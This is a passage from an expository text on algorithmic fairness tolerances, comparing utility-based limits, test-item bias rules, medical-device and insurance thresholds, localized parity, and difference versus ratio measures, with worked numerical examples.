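In one mortgage example, a buyer puts $90,000 towards a $300,000 house. After ten years, a buyer who repays is $310,000 better off and a buyer who defaults is $160,000 better off, while an applicant who was rejected and rented is $190,000 better off. The bank accepts 80% of each group, and 95% of the standard group's borrowers repay, compared with 90% of the protected group's. This means 76% of the standard group's applicants are accepted and repay, compared with 72% of the protected group's. Since repaying leaves a buyer $150,000 better off than defaulting, the utility gap between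 the groups is $150,000 × (0.76 − 0.72), or $6,000.

If 90% of accepted borrowers continue to repay, the bank would have to raise the protected group's acceptance rate to about 86% to close this gap. With these stakes, a mortgage is better than renting for anyone with more than a 20% chance of repaying. Fadina and Schmidt say the bank could instead close the gap by lowering the group's acceptance rate to 60%, because default is worse than renting. Their calculation is wrong because it assumes that 72% of the group would still get a mortgage and repay it, which is impossible if the bank accepts only 60%. At the same 90% repayment rate, the cut would widen the gap to $27,000.

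### Multiplying a rate gap by its stake

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, give a simpler conversion for individual fairness definitions. Suppose a favorable decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it. A group's average utility is then the value of rejection plus the selection rate times the stake, which is the difference in value between selection and rejection. Subtracting one group's average from the other's leaves

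utility gap = gap in selection rates × stake.

They call this the "partial fulfillment" of demographic parity, and they prove matching results for equal opportunity and predictive parity. The three definitions involve different stakes and average over different people.

| Definition | People it averages over | Rate gap (points) | Stake | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All applicants | 9 | $10,000 for getting a loan | $900 |
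| Equal opportunity | Those who would repay | 4 | $10,000 for getting a loan | $400 |
| Predictive parity | Those accepted | 4.9 | $15,000 between repaying and defaulting | $730 |

A $500 limit on the utility gap therefore allows a gap of five points for demographic parity and equal opportunity but only 3.3 points for predictive parity. The system passed a five-point limit on predictive parity but fails this stricter one.

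Each definition in the table also depends on an assumption. The $900 figure assumes that even borrowers who default gain $10,000. Equal opportunity assumes that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and it leaves out what happens to the others. Baumann and colleagues think people could reasonably dispute both assumptions and want designers to state them openly.

All these conversions also assume that the stakes are the same for both groups. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) points out that a decision may do less harm to people with more resources or stronger support networks. If a default costs members of B $8,000 rather than $5,000, the utility gap in the loan example rises to $1,320. If B's repayment and default shares matched A's, the gap would still be $240, so even a tolerance of zero on rates could not guarantee equal results.

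### When a larger gap leaves everyone better off

Limiting the utility gap makes sense if the goal is equality between groups. Baumann and colleagues compare that view with others from political philosophy, which can lead to different judgments about the same gap. Suppose the lender can keep its current system, reject more members of A, or buy better data on both groups.

| Policy | A's average | B's average | Utility gap |
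|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | $4,400 | $3,350 | $1,050 |
| Reject more of A | $3,350 | $3,350 | $0 |
| Buy better data | $5,000 | $3,600 | $1,400 |

An egalitarian who cares only about the gap prefers to reject more of A, although this helps nobody. The leveling-down objection criticizes egalitarianism for this kind of preference. Maximin, which aims to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, favors better data because B then gets $3,600. Prioritarianism, which adds up the groups' utilities but gives the worse-off group extra weight, also favors better data. Sufficientarianism requires only that each group have enough. All three policies meet this standard if enough means $3,000, but only better data does if it means $3,500.

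A $1,200 limit on the gap would rule out the policy that is best for both groups. To avoid this, Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equal averages only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness rule.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a realistic example from medical screening, using diabetes risks estimated from US health survey data on 18,000 adults. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above about 1.5%, which includes 93% of Asian patients but only 76% of white patients. To equalize the rates at 85%, doctors would have to screen white patients with a risk as low as 1% and turn away Asian patients with a risk of up to 2.5%. The 17-point gap results from giving each patient the better option, so a limit that forced doctors to narrow it would make some people in both groups worse off.

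Averages also don't show how many people fare badly. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) applies sufficientarianism, the view that everyone should have enough, to individuals and compares the share of each group that falls short. If "enough" means not being left worse off by the loan, 8% of A and 9% of B fall short. The same decisions produce a gap of $1,050 when groups are compared by their averages and one percentage point when they are compared by the share falling short.

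### Who supplies the stakes

Someone has to choose τ and the value of each outcome, since no fairness formula can determine them. Fadina and Schmidt base the value of a degree on a published study and describe their utilities as common benchmarks, not as what each student experiences. Baumann and colleagues admit that utilities are hard to define in practice and leave a general method for defining them to others.

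How the consequences are valued can determine whether a firm meets the limit. The mortgage example assumes that the house rises in value from $300,000 to $400,000. If the price stayed flat, a buyer who repaid would end up with $210,000 instead of $310,000, and the utility gap would fall from $6,000 to $2,000. A bank under a $5,000 limit would then pass instead of fail, even though its lending decisions were the same. A firm that set these values itself could get the same result by undervaluing what applicants lose.

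An alternative is to ask the people responsible for a program what they value. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that might pay for clients' rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail. With a budget of $80,000, the plan that gets the most people to court would spend $7.40 per white client but $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse.

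The method penalizes gaps between groups instead of setting a maximum. Policymakers assign a value to each court appearance and each ride, and a penalty to every dollar by which a group's average spending differs from the overall average. A program then finds the plan with the highest total value, and policymakers accept whatever gap remains under that penalty. As with a trade-off curve, they have to decide for themselves how to weigh the gap against appearances and rides.

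### What gap people say they would accept

Few studies have asked the public to set a tolerance. According to *I think this is fair*, the level of unfairness that people will accept is largely unexplored. The three studies below all asked laypeople rather than practitioners.

In *EARN Fairness* (2024), Luo, Nakao and colleagues showed 18 people without AI training a credit-rating model and an interactive guide to fairness measures. Each person then set a limit on the gap between groups. The limits averaged 9.3 percentage points and ranged from 0 to 30. Nine of the 18 set limits that would have allowed the nine-point gap in the running example. The participants later negotiated in teams which measure to use, but not how large a gap to allow.

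*I think this is fair* asked 26 people to set a limit for each combination of personal characteristic and fairness measure, again for credit ratings. The average limit was 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others, and 6% for counterfactual fairness on age, which requires that changing only a person's age not change the decision. Some participants first wanted perfect fairness and relaxed their limits only because they doubted it was feasible. They also tolerated less unfairness when they thought the harm was greater, which fits the idea that ε should shrink as the stakes grow.

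The study calls these limits stricter than the 20% deviation allowed by the four-fifths rule. But that rule limits the ratio between the groups' rates, so if a lender approves 10% of the group with the higher approval rate, the rule allows a gap of only two percentage points.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) showed 30 Black and 30 white respondents 200 pairs of similar defendants each from the COMPAS data and asked whether the difference between the two risk scores in each pair was acceptable. The defendants in each pair were of the same race, so the answers concern consistency within a group, not gaps between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median accepted difference was about 0.04 for Black respondents and 0.06 for white respondents. Opinions varied too much within each panel for the medians to establish a difference between the panels.

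Shah also found that a system could meet these limits without changing how it treated anyone. Moving every score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5 reduced the share of pairs over the limit from 22% to zero. Every decision at a cutoff of 0.5 stayed the same, although the scores became much less informative.

None of the three studies asked people how large a loss they would accept for themselves or their group. They provide some evidence about ε but none about τ.

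### Whether a tolerated gap is a wrong

A regulator who accepts a gap might think that the gap wrongs nobody, that it wrongs people for a good enough reason, or only that nobody has proved that it wrongs anyone.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a gap between groups can arise without any unfairness. He imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the labels and ignores the rooms. Suppose each room has 100 coins, and 60 coins in one room and 40 in the other have a 75% chance of landing heads, while the rest have a 25% chance. If the predictor predicts heads only for the 75% coins, it will correctly identify about 82% of the heads in the first room and 67% in the second. The true positive rates differ by 15 points, even though the predictor is about as fair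 to each person as it could be.

This shows that a gap in true positive rates is not unfair in itself. A real lender's gap may still be unfair, because the lender has to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying and may do so less accurately for one group. The chances themselves may also reflect past injustice.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, but is not itself unfair. In the running example, the ratio is 80 to 120 for A and 90 to 120 for B. On this view, an auditor uses a tolerance to decide when to stop investigating, and a system that passes may still be unfair. The federal agencies that adopted the four-fifths rule used it in much the same way.

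Hertweck and colleagues come closest to describing a justified wrong. Their ideal is that every individual gets what justice requires. No real system achieves this, so they ask whether one group unfairly bears the shortfalls. In their example, a teacher grades students who all deserve a B but gives a C to everyone in one small group. Grades vary little across the class, yet the pattern is unjust. A bank that decided loans by tossing a coin, by contrast, would treat the groups alike but fail many individuals who deserved a loan.

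They conclude that a system has to pass two tests, one for how far it departs from the ideal and one for how the departures are distributed. When improving one makes the other worse, they say, how to balance them is a moral question. If a designer accepts an unfair pattern because removing it would fail more individuals, the people it disadvantages still have a complaint, even if the decision was right.

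The three views differ in what the decision-maker owes afterwards. If the gap is innocent, the decision-maker owes nothing. If the gap just hasn't been proven to be a wrong, the decision-maker should keep records and look again when it has more data. If the gap is a justified wrong, the decision-maker should make some effort to make up for the loss, and close the gap once it can do so without giving up too much.

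An institution may owe a group more than the size of the average gap suggests. In the college example, the $1,000 utility gap is an average, and no applicant loses $1,000. If dropping out costs nothing, the gap means that about six more of every 1,000 applicants from one group miss out on a degree worth $170,000. The college usually can't tell which six, so it would have to help the whole group, for example by paying for tutoring that raises the group's completion rate.

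## Limits and parity definitions written for one field

Some regulators and researchers set the allowed gap between groups for a single field, and sometimes define parity for that field too. They do this because errors cause different kinds of harm in different fields, and specialists in each field know things about that harm that a general rule leaves out. A wrong reading from an oxygen monitor, for example, does a different kind of harm from a wrongly rejected loan.

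### Test questions

In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest US test maker, over the licensing exam for insurance agents in Illinois. The company argued that the exam discriminated against Black candidates and had little to do with the job. The two sides settled in 1984. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported that ETS had to build new exams from questions that met two conditions, as long as it had enough of them. At least 40% of Black test takers, of white test takers and of all test takers had to have answered the question correctly, and the Black and white rates had to be less than 15 percentage points apart.

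Martin Shapiro, a psychologist who helped design the settlement for Golden Rule, argued that if two questions cover the same content at the same difficulty, there is no plausible reason to use the one with the larger gap. ETS's general counsel replied that inferring bias from different results was "an unwarranted inferential leap".

A raw gap between two groups on a test question can come from a flaw in the question or from a difference in what the groups have learned. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call the raw gap "impact" and distinguish it from differential item functioning (DIF). Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, writes that DIF occurs when people in different groups have about the same knowledge and skill but perform very differently on a question. ETS usually matches people by total test score, then compares a "focal" group, such as Black or female test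 takers, with a "reference" group, generally white or male test takers.

The two approaches can give completely different results. Suppose 70% of the reference group and 40% of the focal group get high scores on the whole test, and the rest get low scores.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group correct, high scorers / low scorers | 90% / 40% | 95% / 90% |
| Focal group correct, high scorers / low scorers | 90% / 40% | 88% / 80% |
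| Raw gap (points) | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Golden Rule standard | Not met | Met |
| Gap between matched people | None | Large |

Question 1 is equally hard for equally skilled people in both groups, but it fails the Golden Rule standard because it separates strong candidates from weak ones so well. Question 2 is harder for the focal group at both skill levels, but it passes because nearly everyone gets it right. A test maker who followed the settlement would tend to discard questions that measure skill and keep some that are biased. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the procedure to the SAT, the college admissions test, and similarly found that it was ineffective at detecting biased questions and could make tests less reliable and less valid.

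ETS measures DIF with the Mantel-Haenszel statistic, which two medical statisticians devised in 1959 for studies of disease. At each total score, the analyst compares the odds of a correct answer in the two groups. The statistic combines these comparisons into one odds ratio, and ETS converts it to its own scale of difficulty:

D = −2.35 × ln(reference group's odds / focal group's odds).

A negative D means the question is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group. ETS then sorts questions by the absolute value of D.

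| Category | Condition | Use in a new test |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from zero | First choice |
| B | Everything else | Allowed if A questions run short, smaller values first |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1.0 | Only if essential, with written reasons and an independent reviewer's agreement |

A value of 1.5 means the reference group's odds are about 1.9 times the focal group's. If 60% of the reference group answer correctly at some score level, about 44% of the focal group do. If 90% of the reference group answer correctly, about 83% of the focal group do. The same cutoff therefore allows a gap of 16 percentage points on a moderately hard question but only seven on an easy one. Zieky doesn't explain why ETS chose 1.0 and 1.5.

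ETS uses the categories to prompt a review, and its reviewers can decide that a large difference is fair. In Zieky's example, women may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally skilled men do. The question is fair on a licensing test for nurses, who all need to know the answer, but might be unfair on a test of general knowledge. If ETS can calculate DIF only after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test examine every C question, and ETS drops any that may be unfair before reporting scores.

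Because the rule uses both the size of the estimated difference and its statistical significance, a question's category also depends on how many people took it. A question with an estimate of 2.0 is in category C if the standard error is 0.4, in B if it is 0.7, and in A if it is 1.1, because the estimate is then no longer significantly different from zero. A question with a large estimated difference can therefore end up in category A, which test developers are supposed to prefer, because there is little data on it.

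Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the C rule often misses DIF even in large samples. This must be partly because the rule requires the estimate itself to reach 1.5. If a question's true value is exactly 1.5, about half of all estimates will fall below the cutoff however many people take the test. Loosening the rule, however, could produce more false alarms. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing company ACT, warns that when a test maker flags only about 5% of questions, many of those flags may be false alarms, and that a higher threshold would remove some of them but miss more real cases.

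The matching would also fail to show a problem if every question were harder for one group by the same amount, because that group's total scores would fall too and no single question would stand out. ETS removes questions with high DIF from the total and matches people again, which helps when a few questions are bad but not when they all are. For that case, ETS relies on separate evidence that the scores are valid.

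ETS still reports DIF analyses, for example in the California Department of Education's *Summative English Language Proficiency Assessments for California 2024–25 Technical Report* (2026).

### Oxygen readings and insurance approvals

The link between the number and the harm is clearer for medical devices. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip. Many oximeters read too high for patients with dark skin, which absorbs more of the light. In a 2020 study of hospital patients with readings of 92% to 96%, Sjoding and colleagues found that true oxygen saturation was below 88% in about 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients.

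In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that would limit how much a pulse oximeter's average error may differ between skin-tone groups. The limit is 3.5 percentage points when true oxygen saturation is between 70% and 85%, and 1.5 points above that. The FDA also asks manufacturers to test at least 150 people. Its previous guidance, from 2013, accepted as few as ten, two of whom had to have dark skin.

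The stricter limit applies where a small error is most likely to change treatment. Suppose a doctor gives oxygen to anyone whose reading is below 90%. A patient whose true saturation is 88% still gets oxygen if the device reads 1.5 points too high, but not if it reads 3.5 points too high. At a true saturation of 78%, the patient gets oxygen with either error. A single tolerance would be too loose near 90% or needlessly strict near 75%.

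The FDA's draft guidance also limits overall error, so a manufacturer can't comply by making the device equally inaccurate for everyone. Even final FDA guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its device is safe and effective.

A 2021 Colorado law forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, among other traits. In September 2023, the state's insurance regulator proposed tests for life insurers. An insurer would have to investigate further if the difference in approval rates between racial groups was statistically significant and at least five percentage points. For premiums, the trigger was a 5% difference in the price per $1,000 of coverage. Huang and Hooker, who used the 5% figure in their audit of car insurance, still described the regulation as a draft in 2026.

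As in hiring, crossing the limit only starts an inquiry. The insurer would have to find out which of its data sources produced the difference. Unlike the FDA's limits, which roughly correspond to a particular harm, the five-point limit isn't based on any particular harm to an applicant.

Insurers would estimate race from applicants' names and addresses, and errors in those estimates also weaken the limit. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants, and that one in five people in each estimated group really belongs to the other. The measured rates are then 88.8% and 85.2%, so a true gap of six points is measured as 3.6 and doesn't trigger an inquiry. A regulator who wanted to catch true gaps of five points would have to set the trigger at three.

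### Parity only at the cutoffs that matter

A field can also choose where on a scale of scores to require equality. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, argue that matching two groups' whole distributions of predictions often makes the predictions much less accurate for little benefit. Pay reporting rules in the EU and the UK focus on medians and quartiles, and lending audits use approval rates at the cutoffs lenders apply. Charpentier and colleagues propose requiring parity only at such points.

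In one version of the rule, the designer picks one or more cutoffs, and every group must have the same share of people below each cutoff as the whole population does. In another, the designer also fixes that share, for example at 40%. Neither version allows any gap between groups at the chosen cutoffs, or limits the gaps elsewhere.

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. It approves anyone with at least 660 and gives its best interest rate to anyone with at least 740. In group A, 700 people reach 660 and 300 reach 740. In group B, 500 reach 660 and 150 reach 740. Scores between the two cutoffs are evenly spread, and group B has five people at each score just below 660.

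If the lender requires parity only at 660, the share approved must be 60% in both groups. The method of Charpentier and colleagues gets there in three steps:

1. The lender trains an ordinary model and keeps its scores as a starting point.
2. An algorithm sets a price for being on the wrong side of the cutoff. In group B the price applies to scores below 660, and in group A to scores of 660 or more.
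3. Each person gets the score that minimizes the squared change from the original plus the price.

Moving a score is worthwhile only if the square of the change is less than 420. Moving a member of B from 640 to 660 qualifies, because 20² is 400, but moving one from 639 does not, because 21² is 441. So the 100 members of B with scores from 640 to 659 move up to 660, and the 100 members of A with scores from 660 to 679 move down to 659. Everyone else keeps the same score.

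| Share at or above the cutoff | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 660 (approval) | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 700 | 50% | 32.5% | 50% | 32.5% |
| 740 (best rate) | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |

The lender has closed a 20-point gap in approvals by changing one score in ten. But members of group A are still twice as likely to get the best rate. To reach parity in the best rate too, the lender would have to move another 75 people in each group.

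The result is also fragile, because a hundred members of B now have a score of exactly 660. If the lender raises the cutoff to 661, they all lose their loans and a gap of about ten points opens. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can change rankings near a cutoff and create discontinuities. In the example, two members of A who had scores of 679 and 680 end up 21 points apart.

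They tested the method on simulated data and on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, which they grouped by share of Black residents. Parity at a few points reduced the differences there and usually changed predictions less than matching the whole distribution did. In the simulations, they measured how far the adjusted predictions were from the original model's, so those results don't show how much further from the truth the predictions moved.

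Their guarantee on new data also depends on how finely the method divides the scale. They recommend setting the number of possible scores to about the cube root of the number of people used for the adjustment, which is no more than 16 for a sample of 4,000. Their simulations used 201 possible scores with samples of that size, which makes the guarantee weak.

Localized parity is a sensible rule for a lender that makes one decision at a fixed cutoff. It suits a credit bureau less well, because the bureau's customers choose their own cutoffs and the bureau can't know at which ones equality will matter.

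### Which error, and which groups

Criminal justice is a harder case because people in the field disagree about which error matters more. Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to detain or release. A false negative is a low-risk label for someone who goes on to reoffend, and a false positive is a high-risk label for someone who doesn't.

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose minimizing a weighted total of errors while keeping false negative rates within a tolerance of each other across groups. They expect the tolerance to make a solution easier to find and allow higher accuracy than exact equality would. They also think choosing the weights openly would make people trust the system more.

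The formula in the paper doesn't do this. It counts only false negatives, so a court could get a perfect result by labeling every defendant high-risk. No group would then have any false negatives, and there would be no gap. The paper also defines the false negative rate with the formula for the false positive rate, under which the perfect system labels nobody high-risk. A version that matches the description would be

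minimize the sum over groups of *W* × (α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate),

with no two false negative rates more than τ apart. Here *W* is a group's share of the population, and α and β are the weights on the two errors.

Someone still has to choose the weights in the corrected version. For cancer screening, Wu and colleagues suggest that a missed case could be more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, because a false alarm only leads to another test. For criminal justice, they give no figure and say the balance seems "inherently vague and tough", which is a problem for the idea that each field knows which error is harmful. Their example tolerance for criminal justice, 5%, applies to the predicted rate of reoffending, not to false negatives.

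The choice of error also determines who benefits. In the data that ProPublica published on COMPAS, 461 of the 966 white defendants who reoffended had a low-risk label (47.7%), compared with 532 of 1,901 Black defendants (28.0%). The software could reach a five-point tolerance in either of two ways:

- **Label more white defendants high-risk.** This would mean relabeling 143 white defendants who reoffended. If the new labels were as reliable as the existing ones, about 99 white defendants who did not reoffend would get the label too. The gap in false positive rates would fall from 21 points to about 15, without helping any Black defendant.
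- **Label fewer Black defendants high-risk.** About 280 who reoffended would move to the low-risk group, and at the same reliability about 165 who did not reoffend would lose a label they should never have had.

An objective that counts only false negatives always favors labeling more white defendants high-risk. ProPublica originally complained that Black defendants were wrongly labeled high-risk, and optimizing for this objective could address that complaint by wrongly labeling more white defendants high-risk.

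Better models may ease the conflict. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on research on less discriminatory alternatives to argue that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives, and reports supporting results. Others doubt that equal error rates are the right aim. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, shows that most prominent fairness measures equalize some form of accuracy, and argues that equal accuracy is hard to measure and not enough for equal justice.

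Wu and colleagues also warn that a designer who limits gaps between races may still miss gaps between smaller groups. Combining race, religion, country of origin and similar traits can produce more than a thousand groups, each needing its own limit and data.

Movement data makes this problem larger, because the groups aren't known in advance. Lettich and colleagues ask whether a model treats people differently based on the places where they regularly spend time. Their method divides a map into cells and finds where, how often and for how long each person stops. It then searches for combinations of cells whose visitors get different decisions from everyone else. The cells don't have to be next to each other, so a group might consist of people who go to one place of worship and shop at a supermarket across town.

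A statistic first developed for finding clusters of disease takes the place of a tolerance in percentage points. It checks whether a group's results differ by more than chance would produce. That suits a search through many possible groups, where some large gaps will appear by chance. But as with any significance test, a small gap will count if the group is large enough, while a large gap in a small group may not. A significant difference is also not necessarily unfair, because people who share a routine may also have similar incomes or credit histories.

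The result also depends on where the boundaries between the map's cells fall. Suppose 200 people who visit an area get loans 40% of the time, and everyone else gets them 60% of the time. If the auditor draws larger cells that combine these people with 800 others, the combined approval rate is 56%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to four. A lender that drew its own map could hide the gap this way. Lettich and colleagues repeat the search on several maps with cells of different sizes and positions. In tests on thousands of artificial data sets, the method detected unfair treatment effectively, though how precisely it located the places involved depended on cell size.

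Equal treatment can be the wrong target for language models. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that US law on the military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer about both is wrong. They wrote roughly 16,000 questions in eight sets. Some ask about facts, such as the law, and others ask for value judgments, such as whether calling a Muslim a terrorist is more harmful than calling a girl one.

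Wang and colleagues give each model one score for how often it distinguishes between groups when it should, and another for how often the distinctions it makes are warranted. A model that never distinguishes has no gap between groups, so it does well on tests that reward identical answers, but its first score is zero. Across ten models, they found that existing methods for reducing bias could backfire by this standard. Anyone can look up the answers to the factual questions, but somebody has to decide what the right distinction is for the value judgments, so a model's score partly measures agreement with the people who wrote the test.

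### A minimum standard for every group

The leveling-down objection applies to any limit that restricts only the gap between groups, because an institution can comply by treating the better-off group worse. *Fair-Enough AI*, by Bambauer and Zarsky, gives the example of a court choosing a tool to predict which defendants are dangerous. One tool is fairly accurate but exaggerates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. Another has the same error rate for every group, but that rate is slightly higher than the first tool's for all of them. A strict limit on the gap would require the second tool, even though it makes more mistakes about Black defendants too.

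An alternative is to cap each group's error and ignore the gap. McGuinness, Powers and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Metrics Ontology*, a catalog of fairness definitions, list this as bounded group loss. A model satisfies it at level ζ (the Greek letter zeta) if

average loss in group *s* ≤ ζ, for every group *s*.

The loss can be any measure of error, so practitioners can choose one that reflects the harms in their field. The training method resembles the two-player game that Agarwal and colleagues used to bound gaps between groups. If a group's loss is over the cap, the second player gives that group's errors more weight, and the program trains another model.

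Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The designer could add random mistakes in A or collect better data on B.

| System | A's error | B's error | Gap (points) | Five-point tolerance | 18% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 20% | 10 | Fails | Fails |
| Random mistakes added in A | 20% | 20% | 0 | Passes | Fails |
| Better data on B | 9% | 16% | 7 | Fails | Passes |

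The tolerance allows the system that harms A without helping B and rules out the one that is better for both, while the cap does the reverse. Adding mistakes in A can never help a designer meet a cap, because it leaves B's error unchanged.

A cap still allows leveling down. All three systems would pass a 20% cap, including the one with the pointless mistakes, so the designer also has to look for the most accurate model among those that meet it.

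Bounded group loss caps each group's error but doesn't make the groups' errors equal, so the catalog is wrong to add that a model under it "will perform equally well for the protected and unprotected groups". A model with an error rate of 2% for A and 18% for B meets an 18% cap, yet a member of B is nine times as likely to suffer a mistake. Two groups with the same error rate can also have very different access to credit, if all of A's mistakes are loans to people who default and all of B's are rejections of people who would repay.

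In the running example, the system makes 200 mistakes about A's 1,000 applicants and 210 about B's, so it would meet a 22% cap on error rates without any change to the nine-point gap in its selection rates. Someone who thinks equal access matters for its own sake would not accept such a cap as a fairness rule.

A designer who doesn't want to choose a cap can instead minimize the error of whichever group has the highest:

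minimize the largest of error(A), error(B), ...

This rule applies the maximin idea from the previous section to mistakes, and it has a similar difficulty with leveling down. In the table, the current model and the one with added mistakes both have a worst error of 20%, so they tie under this rule. A designer can break such ties by comparing the next-worst group.

A more serious objection is that the rule allows almost any loss to one group in exchange for a tiny gain to another. If one model has error rates of 10% for group A and 20% for group B, and another has 19% and 19.9%, the rule selects the second. With 1,000 people in each group, that means 90 more mistakes about A to avoid one about B. This can happen when B's outcomes are harder to predict for reasons the designer can't change. A cap on each group's error rate is more moderate because it requires no further sacrifice once every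 group is under it.

In some fields, a cap is also easier to justify than a tolerance on a gap. Doctors can say how inaccurate an oximeter has to be before it is useless, and that threshold doesn't depend on how well the device works for anyone else. But if no available model can meet the cap for B, the institution has to either drop a useful tool for everyone, which is leveling down again, or use it only for A. Using it only for A may protect B from bad predictions, but it also denies B whatever benefit the tool brings.

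### Who writes the definition

Limits written for one field are hard to compare with those written for another. Nobody can say whether ETS's cutoff of 1.5 on its difficulty scale is stricter than the FDA's limit of 1.5 points of oxygen saturation, but this probably doesn't matter, because tests and oximeters aren't alternatives to each other. The problem is greater when firms in the same field use different definitions. If one lender reports parity at a score of 660 and another at the median, a borrower or regulator can't tell which treats the two groups more equally.

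The catalog by McGuinness and colleagues is a partial remedy. It records how each definition is built from basic statistics such as true and false positive rates, and software can use it to determine which definitions a model satisfies. If both lenders published those statistics, a regulator could judge both by either lender's definition. Checking for parity at other score cutoffs or for DIF would require more detailed data.

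The other danger is that the party being judged helps write the standard. In the Golden Rule case, ETS's counsel told Toch that ETS estimated the "overwhelming majority" of questions on the existing exam already met the limits it had agreed to. Golden Rule had originally asked ETS to remove every question that failed. The 15-point limit that ETS's critics obtained therefore changed little for ETS, although it sounded strict.

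Wu and colleagues, by contrast, worry that a broad definition lets designers make arbitrary changes and call them fairness. They want each definition to be precise, public and supported by the history of the particular problem. In college admissions, they think a Southern school that once excluded Black students should use a different model from a historically Black college. But they also say that the incentives and power of whoever creates an algorithm should limit the definition. A bank could use that argument to excuse any gap that was expensive to close.

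A precise definition is a safeguard only if someone else can challenge it. ETS writes its own rules for DIF, but it brings in outside reviewers and published Zwick's finding that the C rule misses too much in its own research series. Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen cutoffs can hide disparities elsewhere or serve as superficial compliance. They recommend that firms publish their cutoffs and show the results at other cutoffs. In the credit example, a lender following this recommendation would have to report the gap of 17.5 points at a score of 700.

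## How the choice of measure and report changes the verdict

All five ways of setting a tolerance produce a number, but the verdict also depends heavily on how the gap is calculated and which groups are compared.

### Differences and ratios

Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference is one percentage point, which would pass almost any limit. The ratio is 0.5, which would fail almost any limit, because a Black defendant is twice as likely to get a wrong label. One formula links the two forms:

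1 − ratio = difference / larger rate.

Here it gives 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. For the selection rates in the running example it gives 0.09/0.56, or 0.16.

Because a rate can't exceed 1, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher falls short of 1 by at least the difference between them. A system that meets a tolerance of ε for the ratio therefore also meets ε, and any looser tolerance, for the difference. Yeh and colleagues write that it meets any difference tolerance of ε or less, which appears to be a mistake. Rates of 1.00 and 0.80 meet a ratio tolerance of 0.2, but they are 20 percentage points apart and fail a difference tolerance of 0.1. A small difference doesn't guarantee any minimum ratio. Rates of 0.01 and zero are one percentage point apart, but their ratio is zero.

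The difference between two groups' rates closely determines their ratio only when the rates stay well away from zero. With a gap of five percentage points, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher falls 7% to 14% short of 1 if both rates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, but 12% to 83% short if they lie between 0.01 and 0.41.

Yeh and colleagues looked for this pattern in the COMPAS records, comparing Black and white defendants, and in LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled by whether they were lies, grouped by the speaker's party. For each setting, they drew 1.5 million simple models at random and calculated the difference and the ratio between groups for each model. For accuracy, which stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, the difference and the ratio rose and fell together almost linearly. False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and models with the same difference could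 have widely varying ratios.

Removing race or party from the inputs, along with variables that stood in for it, made the differences in error rates much smaller without any fairness training. The ratios between groups' error rates still covered the whole range. So a firm that drops race from its data may meet a limit on the difference in error rates with no further effort, while one group still suffers several times as many errors as the other.

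Most models drawn at random are useless, so this experiment shows what is possible but not what is typical. Yeh and colleagues also trained models to be both accurate and fair. With one common training method, which form they penalized hardly mattered. Another method guarantees with high confidence that the finished model meets its limit. When they used it on COMPAS to limit the difference in false negative rates, the ratios of those rates still varied widely between models.

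They prefer ratios because of these results. When an application calls for differences, for instance because a law specifies them, they recommend reporting both forms. Few researchers seem to have considered which form to use. Yeh and colleagues asked five teams that had trained models with one of the two forms why they chose it, and all five had used differences because earlier papers had.

The same ε is stricter as a limit on ratios than on differences, but a regulator who wants a stricter difference limit can choose a smaller ε. A better argument for ratios is that a small difference between low rates can be a large relative disadvantage. But swapping the two outcomes changes the ratio, a defect that Watkins and colleagues found in the disparate impact metric. In the example of the defendants, the model correctly clears 98% of Black defendants and 99% of white defendants who would not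 reoffend, and wrongly flags the other 2% and 1%. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.99 for those cleared and 0.5 for those flagged, while the difference is one percentage point in both cases.

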